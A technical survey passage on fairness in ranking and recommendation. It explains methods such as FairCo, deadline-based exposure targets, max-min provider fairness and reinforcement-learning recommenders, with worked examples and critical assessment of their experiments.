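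A second change accounts for unwelcome attention. Suppose two doctors are equally relevant to the searches "best dentist" and "rude dentist", and one ranks first for "best dentist" while the other ranks first for "rude dentist". If the top position gets all the attention, each doctor receives one unit and deserves one, so without this change the unfairness is zero. *What's in a Query* multiplies attention and relevance by a number between −1 and 1 that represents whether a search is negative or positive. The doctor ranked first for "best dentist" then has a total of 1 and the other has −1, although both deserve 0, so the unfairness is 2. The calculation depends on classifying searches correctly. The researchers classified them by hand for the doctor data and with a language model for the Wikipedia articles.

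### From attention to what providers gain

Tu, Su and colleagues (2026) question in *Equity vs. Equality* whether attention is the right thing to even out. They calculate a provider's gain from how much the provider values a view and a sale. If a fifth of the users who notice an item buy it, an established brand that values a view at 10 and a sale at 100 gains 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 30 per unit of exposure. At the same purchase rate, a new brand that wants to become known might value both at 100, and would gain 120. If the platform owes them equal gains, the established brand needs four times as much exposure. Amortised exposure is the special case in which a view is worth 1, a sale is worth nothing extra and each provider's target is its average relevance.

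Tu and colleagues also replace the integer program with a faster method, which scores each item by its relevance and how far its provider is behind, then sorts the items by score. In tests with recorded ratings of products, local businesses and beers, a version of this method had the lowest unfairness on three of four datasets. Most of the improvement came from measuring gains instead of exposure. On the musical instrument data, the best method that aimed at fair exposure had an unfairness of about 4,000 by the new measure. A simple rule that always served the provider with the lowest gain relative to its target reduced this to 0.126, and the new method reduced it to 0.101.

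Tu and colleagues had no real figures from platforms for what providers wanted, so they drew the values and targets at random. They suggest that a platform and its providers could negotiate the targets, for instance to protect disadvantaged providers or to give higher returns to those who pay larger promotional fees. If the targets were based on fees, a measured unfairness of zero would mean only that providers received the returns they had paid for.

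## Steering group exposure towards a long-run target

The method of Biega and colleagues solves an optimisation problem for every request. A platform that wants fairness between groups can more simply add a bonus to the relevance scores of all items in a group that has fallen behind in exposure, then sort as usual. Engineers call this proportional control if the bonus grows in proportion to the shortfall. Some thermostats work this way, heating harder the further a room is below the chosen temperature. *Controlling Fairness and Bias in Dynamic Learning-to-Rank* (Morik, Singh and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to rankings under the name FairCo.

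### How FairCo works

FairCo repeats the following steps for every request:

1. Estimate each group's merit, which is the average relevance of its items.
2. Work out the average exposure of each group's items over all steps so far.
3. Divide each group's average exposure by its merit. The disparity between two groups is the difference between their results.
4. Give each group an error equal to its disparity from the group furthest ahead, multiplied by the number of past steps. The leading group has an error of zero.
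5. Sort the items by relevance + λ × error, where λ is a positive constant.

In step 4, multiplying the average gap by the number of steps so far turns it into a running sum, so the bonus depends on all the exposure a group has missed, not just on the last ranking.

Morik and colleagues illustrate the need for such a rule with a news site that shows everyone the same list of 20 articles. Ten are right-leaning, and 51 percent of users want to read only those. The other ten are left-leaning, and the other 49 percent want only those. The two groups of articles therefore have merits of 0.51 and 0.49, but sorting by relevance puts all the right-leaning articles first.

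With the logarithmic weights, the top ten places have an average exposure of 0.454 and the bottom ten 0.250. Exposure per unit of merit is then 0.454/0.51 = 0.89 for the right and 0.250/0.49 = 0.51 for the left, a gap of 0.38 in every round. When the left comes first, it leads by 0.44. With λ at 0.01, FairCo produces this sequence:

| Round | First in the list | Gap in this round | Accumulated gap | Average gap |
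|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 6 | Right | 0.38 | 2.29 | 0.38 |
| 7 | Left | −0.44 | 1.85 | 0.26 |
| 8 | Right | 0.38 | 2.23 | 0.28 |
| 9 | Left | −0.44 | 1.79 | 0.20 |
| 10 | Right | 0.38 | 2.18 | 0.22 |
| 100 | – | 0.38 or −0.44 | About 2 | About 0.02 |
| 1,000 | – | 0.38 or −0.44 | About 2 | About 0.002 |

The left needs a bonus of more than 0.02 to overtake the right, so the accumulated gap has to exceed 0.02/0.01 = 2. That first happens after round 6. After that, the accumulated gap stays between 1.56 and 2.38, so the average gap per round falls roughly as 2/τ after τ rounds. The right comes first in about 53 percent of rounds. Expected clicks fall by only about half a percent.

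An instantaneous measure would show no improvement, because in every round one group gets little more than half as much exposure per unit of merit as the other. The left also never recovers the exposure it missed in the first six rounds, since FairCo keeps the accumulated gap near 2, or about one showing in first place per article, instead of closing it.

Much of the problem comes from showing everyone the same list. If each user saw articles from their preferred side first, the expected gap would be only 0.02 per round, in favour of the left.

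### What the theorem guarantees

Morik and colleagues proved that the average disparity falls to zero at a rate of O(1/τ), which means that it never exceeds some constant divided by the number of steps. The result holds for any positive λ, however unfair the system was before FairCo started. It has these conditions:

- No item belongs to two groups.
- Each group's merit is above zero and stays fixed from the starting step onwards.
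- Relevance scores lie between 0 and 1, and exposure has an upper limit.
- A group that comes entirely above another gets at least as much exposure per unit of merit in that round.

In the proof, when the accumulated gap between two groups exceeds 1/λ, the group behind gets a bonus more than 1 larger than the other's, which no difference in relevance can outweigh. All its items therefore rank above the other group's, and by the last condition the gap cannot grow. Otherwise, one round can add at most a fixed amount Δ to the gap. The accumulated gap therefore never exceeds 1/λ + Δ, or its starting value if that was larger. In the news example, this limit is about 100, far above the actual gap of 2.

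The theorem's guarantee covers the average, not the total. If one group started with an accumulated lead of 500, that lead could remain forever without violating the theorem. In the news example, FairCo would reduce such a lead to about 2.

The last condition fails when merits are very unequal. If the left-leaning articles had a merit of 0.20, they would get 0.36 more exposure per unit of merit than the right-leaning ones even at the bottom of every list. FairCo could not reduce the gap further, and the average would never fall. When the right-leaning articles have a merit of 0.51, the condition holds as long as the merit of the left-leaning ones is above about 0.28.

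The theorem allows any λ, but the choice affects how soon a group gets help:

| λ | Left first promoted | Accumulated gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Round 54 | 19.6 to 20.4 |
| 0.01 | Round 7 | 1.6 to 2.4 |
| 0.1 | Round 2 | −0.2 to 0.6 |

A high λ looks best here because the articles differ so little in relevance. When articles differ more, a high λ can make whole groups swap places from one request to the next, regardless of what users want. With λ at 1, an article that 10 percent of users want ranks above one that 90 percent want once the accumulated gap exceeds 0.8. With λ at 0.01, the gap has to exceed 80. Morik and colleagues warn of this oscillation and found that a λ of 0.01 worked well in all their experiments.

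### Estimating merit from clicks

FairCo requires an estimate of merit, but a new platform has only clicks, which depend on position as well as relevance. Morik and colleagues correct for this by dividing each click by the probability that the user noticed the item, then averaging over all users. Suppose 40 percent of users want an article, and each user has a 50 percent chance of noticing it. Then 20 percent click, and dividing 0.20 by 0.5 gives the correct relevance of 0.40. The correction works however often the article changes position, as long as users always have some chance of noticing it. If users never look far enough down the list, the platform must occasionally move some of the lower items up.

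For personalised rankings, the platform needs the relevance r of each item to each user, which it can't observe when the user doesn't notice the item. Morik and colleagues train a model to produce an estimate R by minimising

R² + (c/p) × (c − 2R),

where c is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, and p is the probability of noticing the item. With probability p the user notices the item, and c equals r. Otherwise c is zero and the second term disappears. The expected value is therefore R² + r(r − 2R) = (r − R)², the ordinary squared error that the platform would minimise if it could see r. In the news simulation, the error of the corrected averages approached zero as more users arrived, while estimates from raw clicks stayed off by about 0.25.

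The correction depends on an accurate estimate of p. If 40 percent of users notice the article and the platform assumes 50 percent, it will estimate a relevance of 0.32 instead of 0.40. A platform that overestimates how far down people look will therefore underrate the groups at the bottom of the ranking, and FairCo will give them a smaller share of exposure.

Dividing by p also does not correct for prejudice among users, so with FairCo, as with the method of Biega and colleagues, the measured disparity can be close to zero even when the scores are biased.

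Revising an estimate can be disruptive too, because FairCo divides all past exposure by the latest merit estimate. If better data put both merits at 0.50 after 1,000 rounds of the news example, the accumulated gap would jump from about 2 to about 30. The left would then come first more than 70 times in a row. This would make up for the earlier mistake in total exposure, but readers would see a one-sided list throughout that run.

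### Tests on news and films

For their main simulation, Morik and colleagues drew 30 articles at a time from a dataset that rates news articles by political leaning. Simulated users had leanings of their own and varied in their openness to other views. The tests compared three ways of producing a single list for everyone:

| Method | Ranking quality | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Sort by raw clicks | Lowest | High |
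| Sort by corrected relevance | Highest | Only slightly lower |
| FairCo | Slightly below the highest | Much lower |

These tests used a version of FairCo that makes clicks, rather than exposure, proportional to merit. The theorem covers only exposure, although Morik and colleagues expect similar proofs to work for other measures.

Another test began with a block of only right-leaning users, followed by an equal number of left-leaning users and then a balanced mix. After 3,000 users, sorting by raw clicks was the most sensitive to the first block. Correcting the clicks removed that sensitivity but left unfairness high, because accurate scores still ranked one side higher. Only FairCo kept unfairness low for every block length tested. It also kept unfairness low when one side had as few as one of the 30 articles.

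Morik and colleagues then compared FairCo with a version of the linear program of Singh and Joachims. They found no evidence that the program performed better, and it requires far more computation. The program needs at least 10,000 variables to rank 100 items, whereas FairCo only has to sort the items.

The film experiment used 100 films from five production companies and 10,000 users from MovieLens, with personalised lists. FairCo again reduced unfairness with only a small loss in quality. Equalising clicks per unit of merit sometimes made exposure less fair, so a platform has to decide which kind of fairness it wants.

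In all these tests, users' tastes were fixed and no users left. The feedback loop could distort what the system learned about relevance, but it couldn't change relevance itself. So although FairCo overcame a head start, the tests don't show that it would help an artist whose early exposure creates a lasting audience.

### Setting a target and a deadline

FairCo compares groups with one another and has no end date. *Ranking with Long-Term Constraints* (Brantley, Fang and colleagues, 2024) instead presents a method that lets a platform, regulator or user set a target for a fixed period. For example, a music service might promise local artists at least half of all exposure over a month, or a shopper might ask for help buying 30 percent of their products locally.

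The platform tries to maximise

total usefulness to users − φ × shortfall at the deadline,

where φ is the cost of missing the target by one unit. Future requests are unknown, so the platform can't calculate the shortfall in advance. Brantley and colleagues get round this with a Lagrange multiplier, which works like a price on exposure:

1. Replace φ × shortfall with μ × (target − total delivered), and choose the μ between 0 and φ that makes this as large as possible. If the platform misses the target, the largest value comes from μ = φ, which gives the original penalty. If it exceeds the target, the bracket is negative and the largest value is zero.
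2. Hold μ fixed for a moment. The problem then splits into separate requests, because each ranking only has to maximise its own usefulness plus μ times the exposure it gives the group. If the same position weights apply to both, sorting by relevance + μ for the group's items achieves this.
3. After each request, raise μ by a small constant γ times the amount by which the group fell short of an equal share of the target. Lower it in the same way if the group got more.
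4. Starting from zero, μ is then γ times the group's accumulated shortfall against a steady schedule.

The resulting rule adds a bonus proportional to the accumulated shortfall, as FairCo does. It follows from a standard method of online optimisation, which handles requests as they arrive, so proportional control has a theoretical basis. The derivation also caps the bonus at φ, so the platform never gives up more relevance for a unit of exposure than the value it has set on that unit.

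Suppose local artists should get 300 units of exposure over 1,000 requests. After 500 requests they should have 150 but have only 130. With γ at 0.01, the bonus is 0.01 × 20 = 0.2, so a local song with a relevance of 0.5 ranks above any non-local song with a relevance below 0.7.

The bonus exists only while there is a shortfall, which makes the length of the period important. If local songs need a bonus of 0.2 to get any exposure, the shortfall has to reach 20 units first and then stays there:

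| Requests in the period | Target | Delivered | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 10 | 67% |
| 1,000 | 300 | 280 | 7% |
| 10,000 | 3,000 | 2,980 | 0.7% |

Raising γ to 0.1 would cut the shortfall to 2 units but increase the risk of oscillation. Brantley and colleagues choose γ by testing many values on past data. A platform with monthly targets could also start each month with the previous month's bonus.

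Chinta, Tran and Katukuri (2026), in *FARE*, instead divide the correction by the time remaining, so the same shortfall brings a larger bonus near the deadline. They also make larger corrections where the click prediction is uncertain, because overriding a doubtful prediction harms users less. They tested the method with at most ten groups, all of which appeared in every list, so the results are weak evidence of how it would perform on a large catalogue.

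### Planning ahead

A steady schedule makes little sense when demand varies. De Pasquale and colleagues give the example of a news site with more sports readers at weekends, when sports articles can gain exposure without reducing relevance. Brantley and colleagues therefore built a predictive controller, which replaces the steady schedule with forecasts of how much exposure a group will receive before the deadline. They compared it with the steady controller and with a "myopic" one that applies the full penalty at any step where the group is behind schedule.

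On KuaiRec, a dataset of short videos, the steady and predictive controllers did about equally well because there was no pattern over time to exploit. On the other real dataset, of television viewing, the task was to double the exposure of a late-night channel. The predictive controller did best, although the test data covered only 48 time slots. All three controllers nearly met their targets when φ was high, but the myopic one lost the most usefulness in doing so.

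These experiments do not directly test the simple bonus rule. Brantley and colleagues used different position weights for usefulness and exposure, and updated μ with a more elaborate method that adapts its step size. They also assumed that each item's relevance was available to the controller when the request arrived.

Planning ahead can make groups wait longer for exposure. In an artificial test with 400 steps, one group was most relevant in the first half and the other in the second. The predictive controller gave each group most of its exposure when it was most relevant, which served users well and could still meet both targets. But a provider in the second group would have received little exposure for the first 200 steps. A platform can limit the wait by adding weekly minimums to a monthly target, since the method allows several targets at once.

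Someone still has to choose the target that the controllers steer towards, and that choice is harder when exposure affects which users stay. *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (2026), a paper on platforms that match people with one another, argues that exposure in proportion to merit is at best a rough proxy for keeping users.

### Errors that accumulate

A controller that acts on a running sum also adds up measurement errors. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Residual-Controlled Multiplier Learning for Stochastic Constrained Decision-Making* that a multiplier fluctuates because it takes in the random error in every estimate it receives.

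The errors also slow convergence. If each step's measured gap has a random error of 0.1, the measured total is typically off by 10 after 10,000 steps. The controller keeps the measured total near its target, so the true total is off by about the same amount. The true average is then off by about 0.001, and this error shrinks in proportion to 1/√τ instead of 1/τ. The slower convergence matters most for targets that a platform must estimate from samples of its data. Exposure calculated from positions has little random error, though it may have systematic error.

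Liu and colleagues store a multiplier that changes slowly and add a separate term for the current shortfall. When the target is comfortably met, the stored value shrinks towards zero, so an old shortfall doesn't keep pushing items up the list. In tests that included a ranking task with exposure limits, this method made the multiplier steadier and brought results closer to the required limits.

### Protecting the worst-off provider

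The methods so far help a group that is behind its target, but the recommender may still have too little data about the group's items to rank them well. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one that proposed "ratio-after-aggregation", address this problem in *LTP-MMF*. They note that systems often treat unseen items as unwanted, which worsens the feedback loop for providers with little exposure.

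Their aim is max-min fairness, which means making the worst-off provider as well off as possible. The method maximises the average click rate plus a weight times the lowest exposure of any provider, relative to the size of each provider's catalogue. It ranks items by

predicted click rate − provider's price + exploration bonus.

The penalty for each provider is again a multiplier, which falls for providers with little exposure and rises for those with a lot. The exploration bonus is larger for users and items the system has little data on. For example, an item with an estimated click rate of 0.30 and a margin of error of 0.20 counts as 0.50, so it ranks above an item at 0.40 with a margin of 0.02, which counts as 0.42. If users don't click on the first item, its margin shrinks and it drops in the ranking.

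Xu and colleagues also derive a limit on regret, the reward lost compared with a system that knows everyone's preferences. Users arrive in batches of T, and the system updates its predictions after each batch. Over N users in total, the regret from fairness is of order N/√T, and the regret from inaccurate predictions is of order √(NT ln(N/T)). Larger batches therefore reduce the regret from fairness but increase the regret from inaccurate predictions.

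The paper combines these into a limit of order N ln N. This grows faster than N, so it does not guarantee that regret per user shrinks over time, although the paper calls it sublinear. The two separate limits do guarantee this if batches get larger as the number of users grows. With T equal to √N, both are of order N^(3/4), apart from logarithmic factors. With a fixed batch size, the fairness limit grows in proportion to N.

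The experiments covered four datasets. In the table, the first number is the average predicted click rate for five-item lists. The second is the worst-off provider's exposure as a fraction of a cap set slightly above its proportional share. P-MMF uses the same kind of prices without the exploration bonus.

| Dataset | FairCo | P-MMF | LTP-MMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp businesses | 0.569 / 0.271 | 0.581 / 0.225 | 0.621 / 0.386 |
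| Amazon beauty products | 0.502 / 0.227 | 0.505 / 0.452 | 0.505 / 0.468 |
| Amazon baby products | 0.496 / 0.253 | 0.493 / 0.533 | 0.498 / 0.534 |
| Steam games | 0.538 / 0.264 | 0.573 / 0.547 | 0.602 / 0.603 |

LTP-MMF had the best combined score on every dataset. Exploration helped a lot on Yelp and somewhat on Steam, but hardly at all on the Amazon data. With lists of 20 on Yelp, the worst-off provider scored higher under P-MMF (0.390) than under LTP-MMF (0.327). On Steam, LTP-MMF did worse than a version without the exploration bonus for about the first 25 rounds, and better after that.

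The comparison with FairCo is less informative because FairCo is designed to give exposure in proportion to relevance, while the test measured exposure relative to catalogue size. The table also uses a λ of 0.5 for FairCo, the same value as the fairness weight in LTP-MMF, although the two constants have different functions. LTP-MMF still performed better when Xu and colleagues varied these constants between 0.001 and 1.

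"Long-term" here refers to the feedback loop, not to a cumulative measure. Xu and colleagues measure the worst-off provider's exposure in each batch and average the results, and their method resets its prices at the start of every batch. If two providers got 100 and 300 showings in one batch and 300 and 100 in the next, the measure would be 100, although each provider averaged 200. The measure is therefore a strict test of fairness within each batch, but it can't show whether the same provider is worst off in every batch.

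Before the tests, Xu and colleagues also removed providers with fewer than five items. This excluded 25 percent of providers on Steam, 51 percent in the beauty data and 61 percent in the baby data, so the results don't cover many of the smallest providers.

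## Training a recommender for long-run fairness by reinforcement learning

The controllers in the previous section mostly respond to a shortfall that already exists. They take relevance scores as given and don't account for how today's list changes what users will want next month. Reinforcement learning tries to account for such effects. A program recommends items, observes the responses and gradually adjusts its policy to increase the total reward it expects over many steps.

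### Recommendation as a Markov decision process

Zhang and Wang (2021), in *Recommendation Fairness*, explain how a video service fits this framework. The state describes the user and the context, such as the time of the request, the action is the video recommended, and the reward depends on the response. The state changes as the user watches more videos. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Long-term Fairness in Recommendation*, add a cost for unfairness:

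| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| State | The last five items the user clicked, and any personal details |
| Action | A list of K items |
| Reward | The number of items in the list that the user clicks |
| Cost | The number of popular items in the list |
| Discount factors | One for future clicks and one for future costs |

The state contains no record of how much exposure each item has had, so the policy, unlike FairCo, can't detect that a group has had too little. It can correct a growing imbalance only if training continues while the system is in use.

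### A term in the reward or a limit on the cost

The simpler way to include fairness is to add it to the reward. Xia, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Guiding Strategy for Item-side Fairness in Interactive Recommendation*, use

reward = user's response − λ × log(share of users who liked the item).

Suppose half of all users like video A, 1 percent like video B, and a particular user would click on A with probability 0.6 and on B with probability 0.3. With λ at 0.1 and natural logarithms, A is worth 0.6 + 0.07 = 0.67 and B is worth 0.3 + 0.46 = 0.76, so the program recommends B. With λ at 0.05, it recommends A. The developer has to experiment to find a λ that divides exposure acceptably. Enough extra clicks can always outweigh the unfairness.

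The developer can instead set a constraint, and the program looks for the policy that gets the most clicks within it. Ge and colleagues limit the ratio of popular to less popular items in the recommendations to α, so popular items can take at most α/(1 + α) of the places. If popular items make up a fifth of the catalogue, equal average exposure per item requires a ratio of 1 to 4, which gives popular items 20 percent of the places.

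Constraints can also protect users. Gohar and colleagues describe "return parity", which requires that the total discounted rewards of two groups differ by no more than a set amount.

### How discounting sets the window

A discount factor γ multiplies a reward n steps ahead by γⁿ. With γ at 0.9, a click ten steps from now counts for 35 percent of a click today. The weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the length of the window in steps.

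Suppose that showing a user an unfamiliar artist costs one click now but brings 0.05 extra clicks at every later step. Those later clicks are worth 0.05 × γ/(1 − γ):

| γ | Sum of weights | Steps that carry 90% of the weight | Value of later clicks | Worth showing the artist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 22 | 0.45 | No |
| 0.99 | 100 | 230 | 4.95 | Yes |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 2,302 | 49.95 | Yes |

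Discounting also weakens a fairness limit. Ge and colleagues start from a cap on popular items at every step, but they constrain the discounted total, which allows later steps to break the cap. If the cap is half of all places, each list has one item and γ is 0.9, the discounted total may reach 5. A policy that showed less popular items for seven steps and popular ones from then on would have a total of 0.9⁷ × 10 = 4.8, which is within the limit. With γ at 0.99, it would need to show less popular items for the first 69 steps. Training might never produce such a policy, but the limit allows it, so analysts should also measure exposure without discounting.

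The length of the window in days depends on what counts as a step. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (2023) applies the discount per session, so a γ of 0.9 covers roughly ten visits to the app. In the paper's simulator, a γ of 0.9 retained users better than a γ of 0, which covers only one session. If the discount were applied per recommendation, a γ of 0.9 would cover about ten items, which a user might see in a few minutes.

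### Popular and less popular films

Ge and colleagues label the 20% of items with the most exposure as popular and the rest as less popular. They argue that a fairness rule that ignores how items change can create new inequality. Suppose items A and B are popular, C and D are less popular, and every list must contain one item from each group. If D gets slightly more clicks than C, the system will keep choosing D, and C will disappear from the lists even though the two groups still appear equally often.

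Their method, FCPO, has three neural networks. An actor chooses items, one critic estimates future clicks and another estimates future costs. FCPO trains the actor by constrained policy optimisation. In each round, the program calculates a change to the actor that should bring more clicks without exceeding the cost limit. It then shrinks the change until the new policy is close to the old one, improves the estimated result and has an estimated cost within the limit.

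The short-term test kept the group labels and the model fixed and scored recommendations against held-out MovieLens ratings. These are the results for lists of 20, with ranking quality as a percentage of the best possible:

| Method | MovieLens 100K: quality / popular share / Gini index | MovieLens 1M: quality / popular share / Gini index |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 5.7 / 100% / 0.97 | 4.6 / 100% / 0.99 |
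| The same, re-ranked for fairness | 4.4 / 91% / 0.83 | 4.0 / 99% / 0.91 |
| FCPO, popular items at most 100% | 9.3 / 86% / 0.97 | 6.4 / 92% / 0.99 |
| FCPO, at most 80% | 7.1 / 66% / 0.95 | 5.1 / 71% / 0.97 |
| FCPO, at most 40% | 2.9 / 37% / 0.73 | 3.5 / 61% / 0.88 |

The second row shows the results for the linear program of Singh and Joachims. FCPO with a limit of 80 percent beat it on both ranking quality and the share of less popular films. But the Gini index hardly fell, so most of the extra exposure must have gone to a small number of less popular films, much like D in the example.

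A limit of 100 percent restricts nothing, so the good results in the third row come from the learning method, not the constraint. On MovieLens 1M, the strictest version also far exceeded its limit, recommending 61 percent popular films when the maximum was 40 percent.

The long-term test ran for 400 recommendation steps. FCPO kept learning throughout, and the labels changed as films gained exposure. The re-ranking method worked in four rounds of 100 recommendations, with new labels only between rounds. Ge and colleagues calculated the Gini index and the popular share from all exposure since the start and charted the results. FCPO reached much lower values on both measures, though it fluctuated more. Ge and colleagues were unsure whether the gap between the methods would eventually close.

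This supports updating the labels often, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning is necessary. A fairer comparison would have updated the re-ranking method's labels just as often.

### When an item changes group

When labels change, a cumulative popular share measures the share of exposure that went to items while they were labelled popular, not the share that went to any fixed set of items. Suppose there are five songs, and the one shown most so far counts as popular. Song A starts with 100 showings, song B with 90 and the other three with 10 each.

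| | Song A | Song B | Songs C, D and E | Popular at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 10 | 60 | 10 each | A |
| Month 2 | 60 | 10 | 10 each | B |
| Total | 70 | 70 | 20 each | – |

The popular song gets 10 percent of exposure each month, so the cumulative popular share is also 10 percent. This is half of what equal treatment would give it, so the platform seems to favour less popular songs. Yet A and B together received 70 percent of all exposure by swapping labels. A platform should therefore report exposure by each item's label when it was shown and the number of items that moved between groups, alongside totals based on the starting labels.

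Such moves are common on short-video platforms. *Revisiting Fairness-aware Interactive Recommendation* found that more than nine in ten videos in two datasets from the Chinese app Kuaishou peaked in popularity within a week. The less popular group therefore contains both new videos that need exposure and old ones that few people still want to watch.

That paper trains a recommender with an extra reward that depends on a video's stage of life. The paper argues for promoting new videos early, but the trained policy mainly moved exposure from declining videos to mature ones and kept the share of growing videos low. The total exposure of the less popular group wouldn't show this shift.

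### A two-level method tested in a simulator

Lu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Begins with State*, divide the task between two policies. The upper one sets two weights according to the user's state, one for relevance and one for fairness. The lower one ranks items by

relevance weight × similarity to the user − fairness weight × log(popularity).

Before either policy acts, a diffusion model is meant to remove the influence of popularity from the user's record. Diffusion models are neural networks that learn to reconstruct data from noisy versions.

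Lu and colleagues justify this step with a strong correlation between how many users a video reached and how many played it. But a video shown to more people will usually have more plays even if the recommender is unbiased, so the correlation is weak evidence that records are distorted.

They tested the method in KuaiSim, a simulator based on Kuaishou data, with sessions of up to 30 or 50 recommendations. They measured session length, reward per step, total reward and the absolute difference between the popular and less popular groups' shares of the lists. The seven baselines were three general methods (A2C, TD3 and BCQ) and four that the paper classes as fairness-aware (MOFIR, DORL, DNaIR and SAC4IR). The table gives the average session length and the difference in shares for the new method and two of the stronger baselines:

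| Dataset and longest session | New method | SAC4IR | BCQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| KuaiRec, 30 | 26.6 / 0.008 | 22.0 / 0.013 | 20.8 / 0.021 |
| KuaiRec, 50 | 34.9 / 0.044 | 33.6 / 0.151 | 34.1 / 0.037 |
| KuaiRand, 30 | 24.1 / 0.011 | 14.0 / 0.674 | 17.1 / 0.295 |
| KuaiRand, 50 | 35.1 / 0.024 | 28.4 / 0.394 | 25.9 / 0.514 |

The new method had the longest sessions and the highest total reward in all four tests. BCQ, which has no fairness objective, had a slightly smaller difference in one test. Both parts of the design seemed to help. On KuaiRec with sessions of up to 30, average length fell to 23.2 without the diffusion model and to 24.3 with a single policy. Each result is an average of only three runs.

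A difference near zero can also leave individual videos with unequal exposure. If each group gets half of the places and the popular group is a fifth of the catalogue, the average popular video gets four times as much exposure as the average less popular one.

### Why session length is weak evidence of fairness

In this version of KuaiSim, simulated users lose patience and leave if the system keeps recommending popular videos. Lu and colleagues added this rule so that fairness would affect what the program learned. Longer sessions in the simulator are therefore not evidence that real users stay longer when exposure is fairer, because the researchers built that effect into the simulator.

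Xia and colleagues, four of whom also worked on that study, specify in their version of the rule that a session ends after three videos in a row from the most popular fifth. A system could avoid this indefinitely by repeatedly showing two popular videos followed by any less popular one, which would give popular videos two thirds of all places.

Their results show that the rule requires little. On KuaiRec, their method kept sessions going for an average of 27.8 of 30 steps, but the Gini index was 0.98. The 100 test sessions contained about 2,800 recommendations, and spreading these evenly over the 3,327 videos would have given an index of about 0.16.

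The method of Xia and colleagues also deliberately changes what users like. Every few steps, an upper policy picks a target in the space of video features, and a lower policy earns extra reward for moving the user's estimated preferences towards it. Zhang and Wang warn of "user tampering", in which a recommender manipulates people's preferences to earn more reward, for instance by polarising news readers. Guiding people towards less popular videos may be more benign, but they still might not agree to it if asked.

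Other studies use different rules for when simulated users leave. *Value Function Decomposition in Markov Recommendation Process* (2025) describes a simulator in the style of KuaiSim in which sessions end when the user's patience runs out, and calls realistic simulation of users an open question. *Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets* (2026) changes KuaiSim's rule so that leaving depends on the user's reactions to the recommendations. It also finds that simulated clicks vary little from user to user. If so, tests in KuaiSim that rely on clicks are weak evidence of how well a method serves people with unusual tastes.

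### Meeting short-term and long-term requirements together

In *Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Lear and Zhang (2024) treat fair decisions and fair long-run conditions as separate requirements. In their loan simulation, decisions are fair if creditworthy applicants in both groups have similar approval rates over the latest 300 steps. They call this short-term fairness, though the measure is already cumulative. Long-run conditions are fair if the groups' credit scores become more alike.

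Their method, F-PPO, handles the first requirement by changing individual decisions. It reverses a decision if the opposite one would narrow the gap and the policy gave the two close enough to equal probability. It then learns from the altered record.

For the second requirement, the program measures the Wasserstein distance between the two groups' scores, which is the average distance people's scores would have to move to make the distributions identical. It then adjusts the reward as follows:

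| Gap in approval rates | Scores move closer | Scores move apart |
|---|---|---|
| Within the limit of 0.05 | Bonus | No change |
| Above the limit | No change | Penalty |

The distance limits how unequal later decisions can be. For example, if the chance of approval changes by at most 0.2 per point of credit score, and the groups' scores are 0.5 points apart, their approval rates can differ by at most 0.1.

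In the loan simulation, the gap in approval rates stayed below 0.1 under F-PPO, under an earlier learning method called A-PPO, and under a rule that enforced equal approval among creditworthy applicants. But the distance between the groups' scores kept growing under A-PPO, while under F-PPO it was the smallest and kept shrinking. Profits were similar. In two further simulations, of assigning inspectors to locations and allocating vaccines, F-PPO again did best on the long-term measure and A-PPO did best on the short-term one.

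None of these cases involves a recommender, but a music platform could apply the same design. It would keep exposure within a limit over each week and reward the policy when two groups' audiences became more alike. However, audiences may differ because of taste, so the platform would first have to decide how much of the difference is unfair.

### Measuring outcomes instead of decisions

Palit, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Eutopia*, also compare decisions with their consequences. They simulate 12,000 men and 12,000 women, whose starting wealth is based on census data. Borrowers who repay become wealthier. Groups apply for more loans when they are wealthier and when the bank has recently approved their members' applications.

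The learning program takes this response into account. Its goal is profit, with an optional fairness term. After 3,000 rounds of deployment, the average results over ten runs were:

| Fairness term | Wealth gap | Men's wealth gain ÷ women's | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,181 | 4.67 | 7.5 million |
| Penalty for unequal approval of creditworthy applicants | 1,087 | 3.98 | 7.4 million |
| Penalty for unequal wealth | 47 | 1.05 | 4.9 million |
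| Bonus for the poorer group's wealth | 3,082 | 0.10 | 1.3 million |

The penalty for unequal approval soon led the bank to meet the requirement. The penalty then faded, and the bank went back to maximising profit. Men started out wealthier, filed four times as many applications and received four times as many loans per person. The share of women who received a loan in each round eventually fell to 1.8 percent, although the bank would have looked fair throughout if judged by its approval rates.

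The last row shows that using outcomes isn't enough by itself. A bonus for the poorer group's wealth left a larger gap than no fairness term at all, this time in women's favour. The results also call for caution because Palit and colleagues mainly judge the methods by the wealth gap, which is what the successful one minimised. Borrowers who default lose nothing in this model, so lending more can never make anyone poorer.

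The basic mechanism could also occur in recommendation. A platform may satisfy a limit on exposure while differences in followers or income keep growing, as happened under exposure parity in the social network that Akpinar and colleagues studied. But the size of the effect doesn't carry over, because a bank can approve every applicant, while a platform has only one first place in each list, so helping one provider always takes attention from another. Few platforms know what providers earn elsewhere, so total income is hard to use as a target.

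### Learning on real providers

Besides raising the usual doubts about simulated users, reinforcement learning learns by making mistakes, unlike a fixed controller. If it trains on a live platform, those mistakes harm real providers. In the loan case, for example, F-PPO makes no corrections during the first 17 training iterations, to keep learning stable. Even after that, it leaves an unfair decision in place if the policy is confident enough.

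Training can also fail late or give different results from run to run. In *Revisiting Fairness-aware Interactive Recommendation*, a version with a single policy did well at first but collapsed after about 10,000 training steps. The same paper tested FCPO in KuaiSim on KuaiRand data, and the difference between the groups averaged 0.31 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.38. Since the difference can't be negative, the groups must have been nearly equal in some runs and very unequal in at least one. A platform would normally deploy the policy from only one run, so the average is a poor guide to what its providers would experience.

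All the fairness results in this section come from simulations or old records. Xia and colleagues cite the high cost of live experiments and leave real-world studies for later. Palit and colleagues also object on ethical grounds to testing harmful rules on real people.

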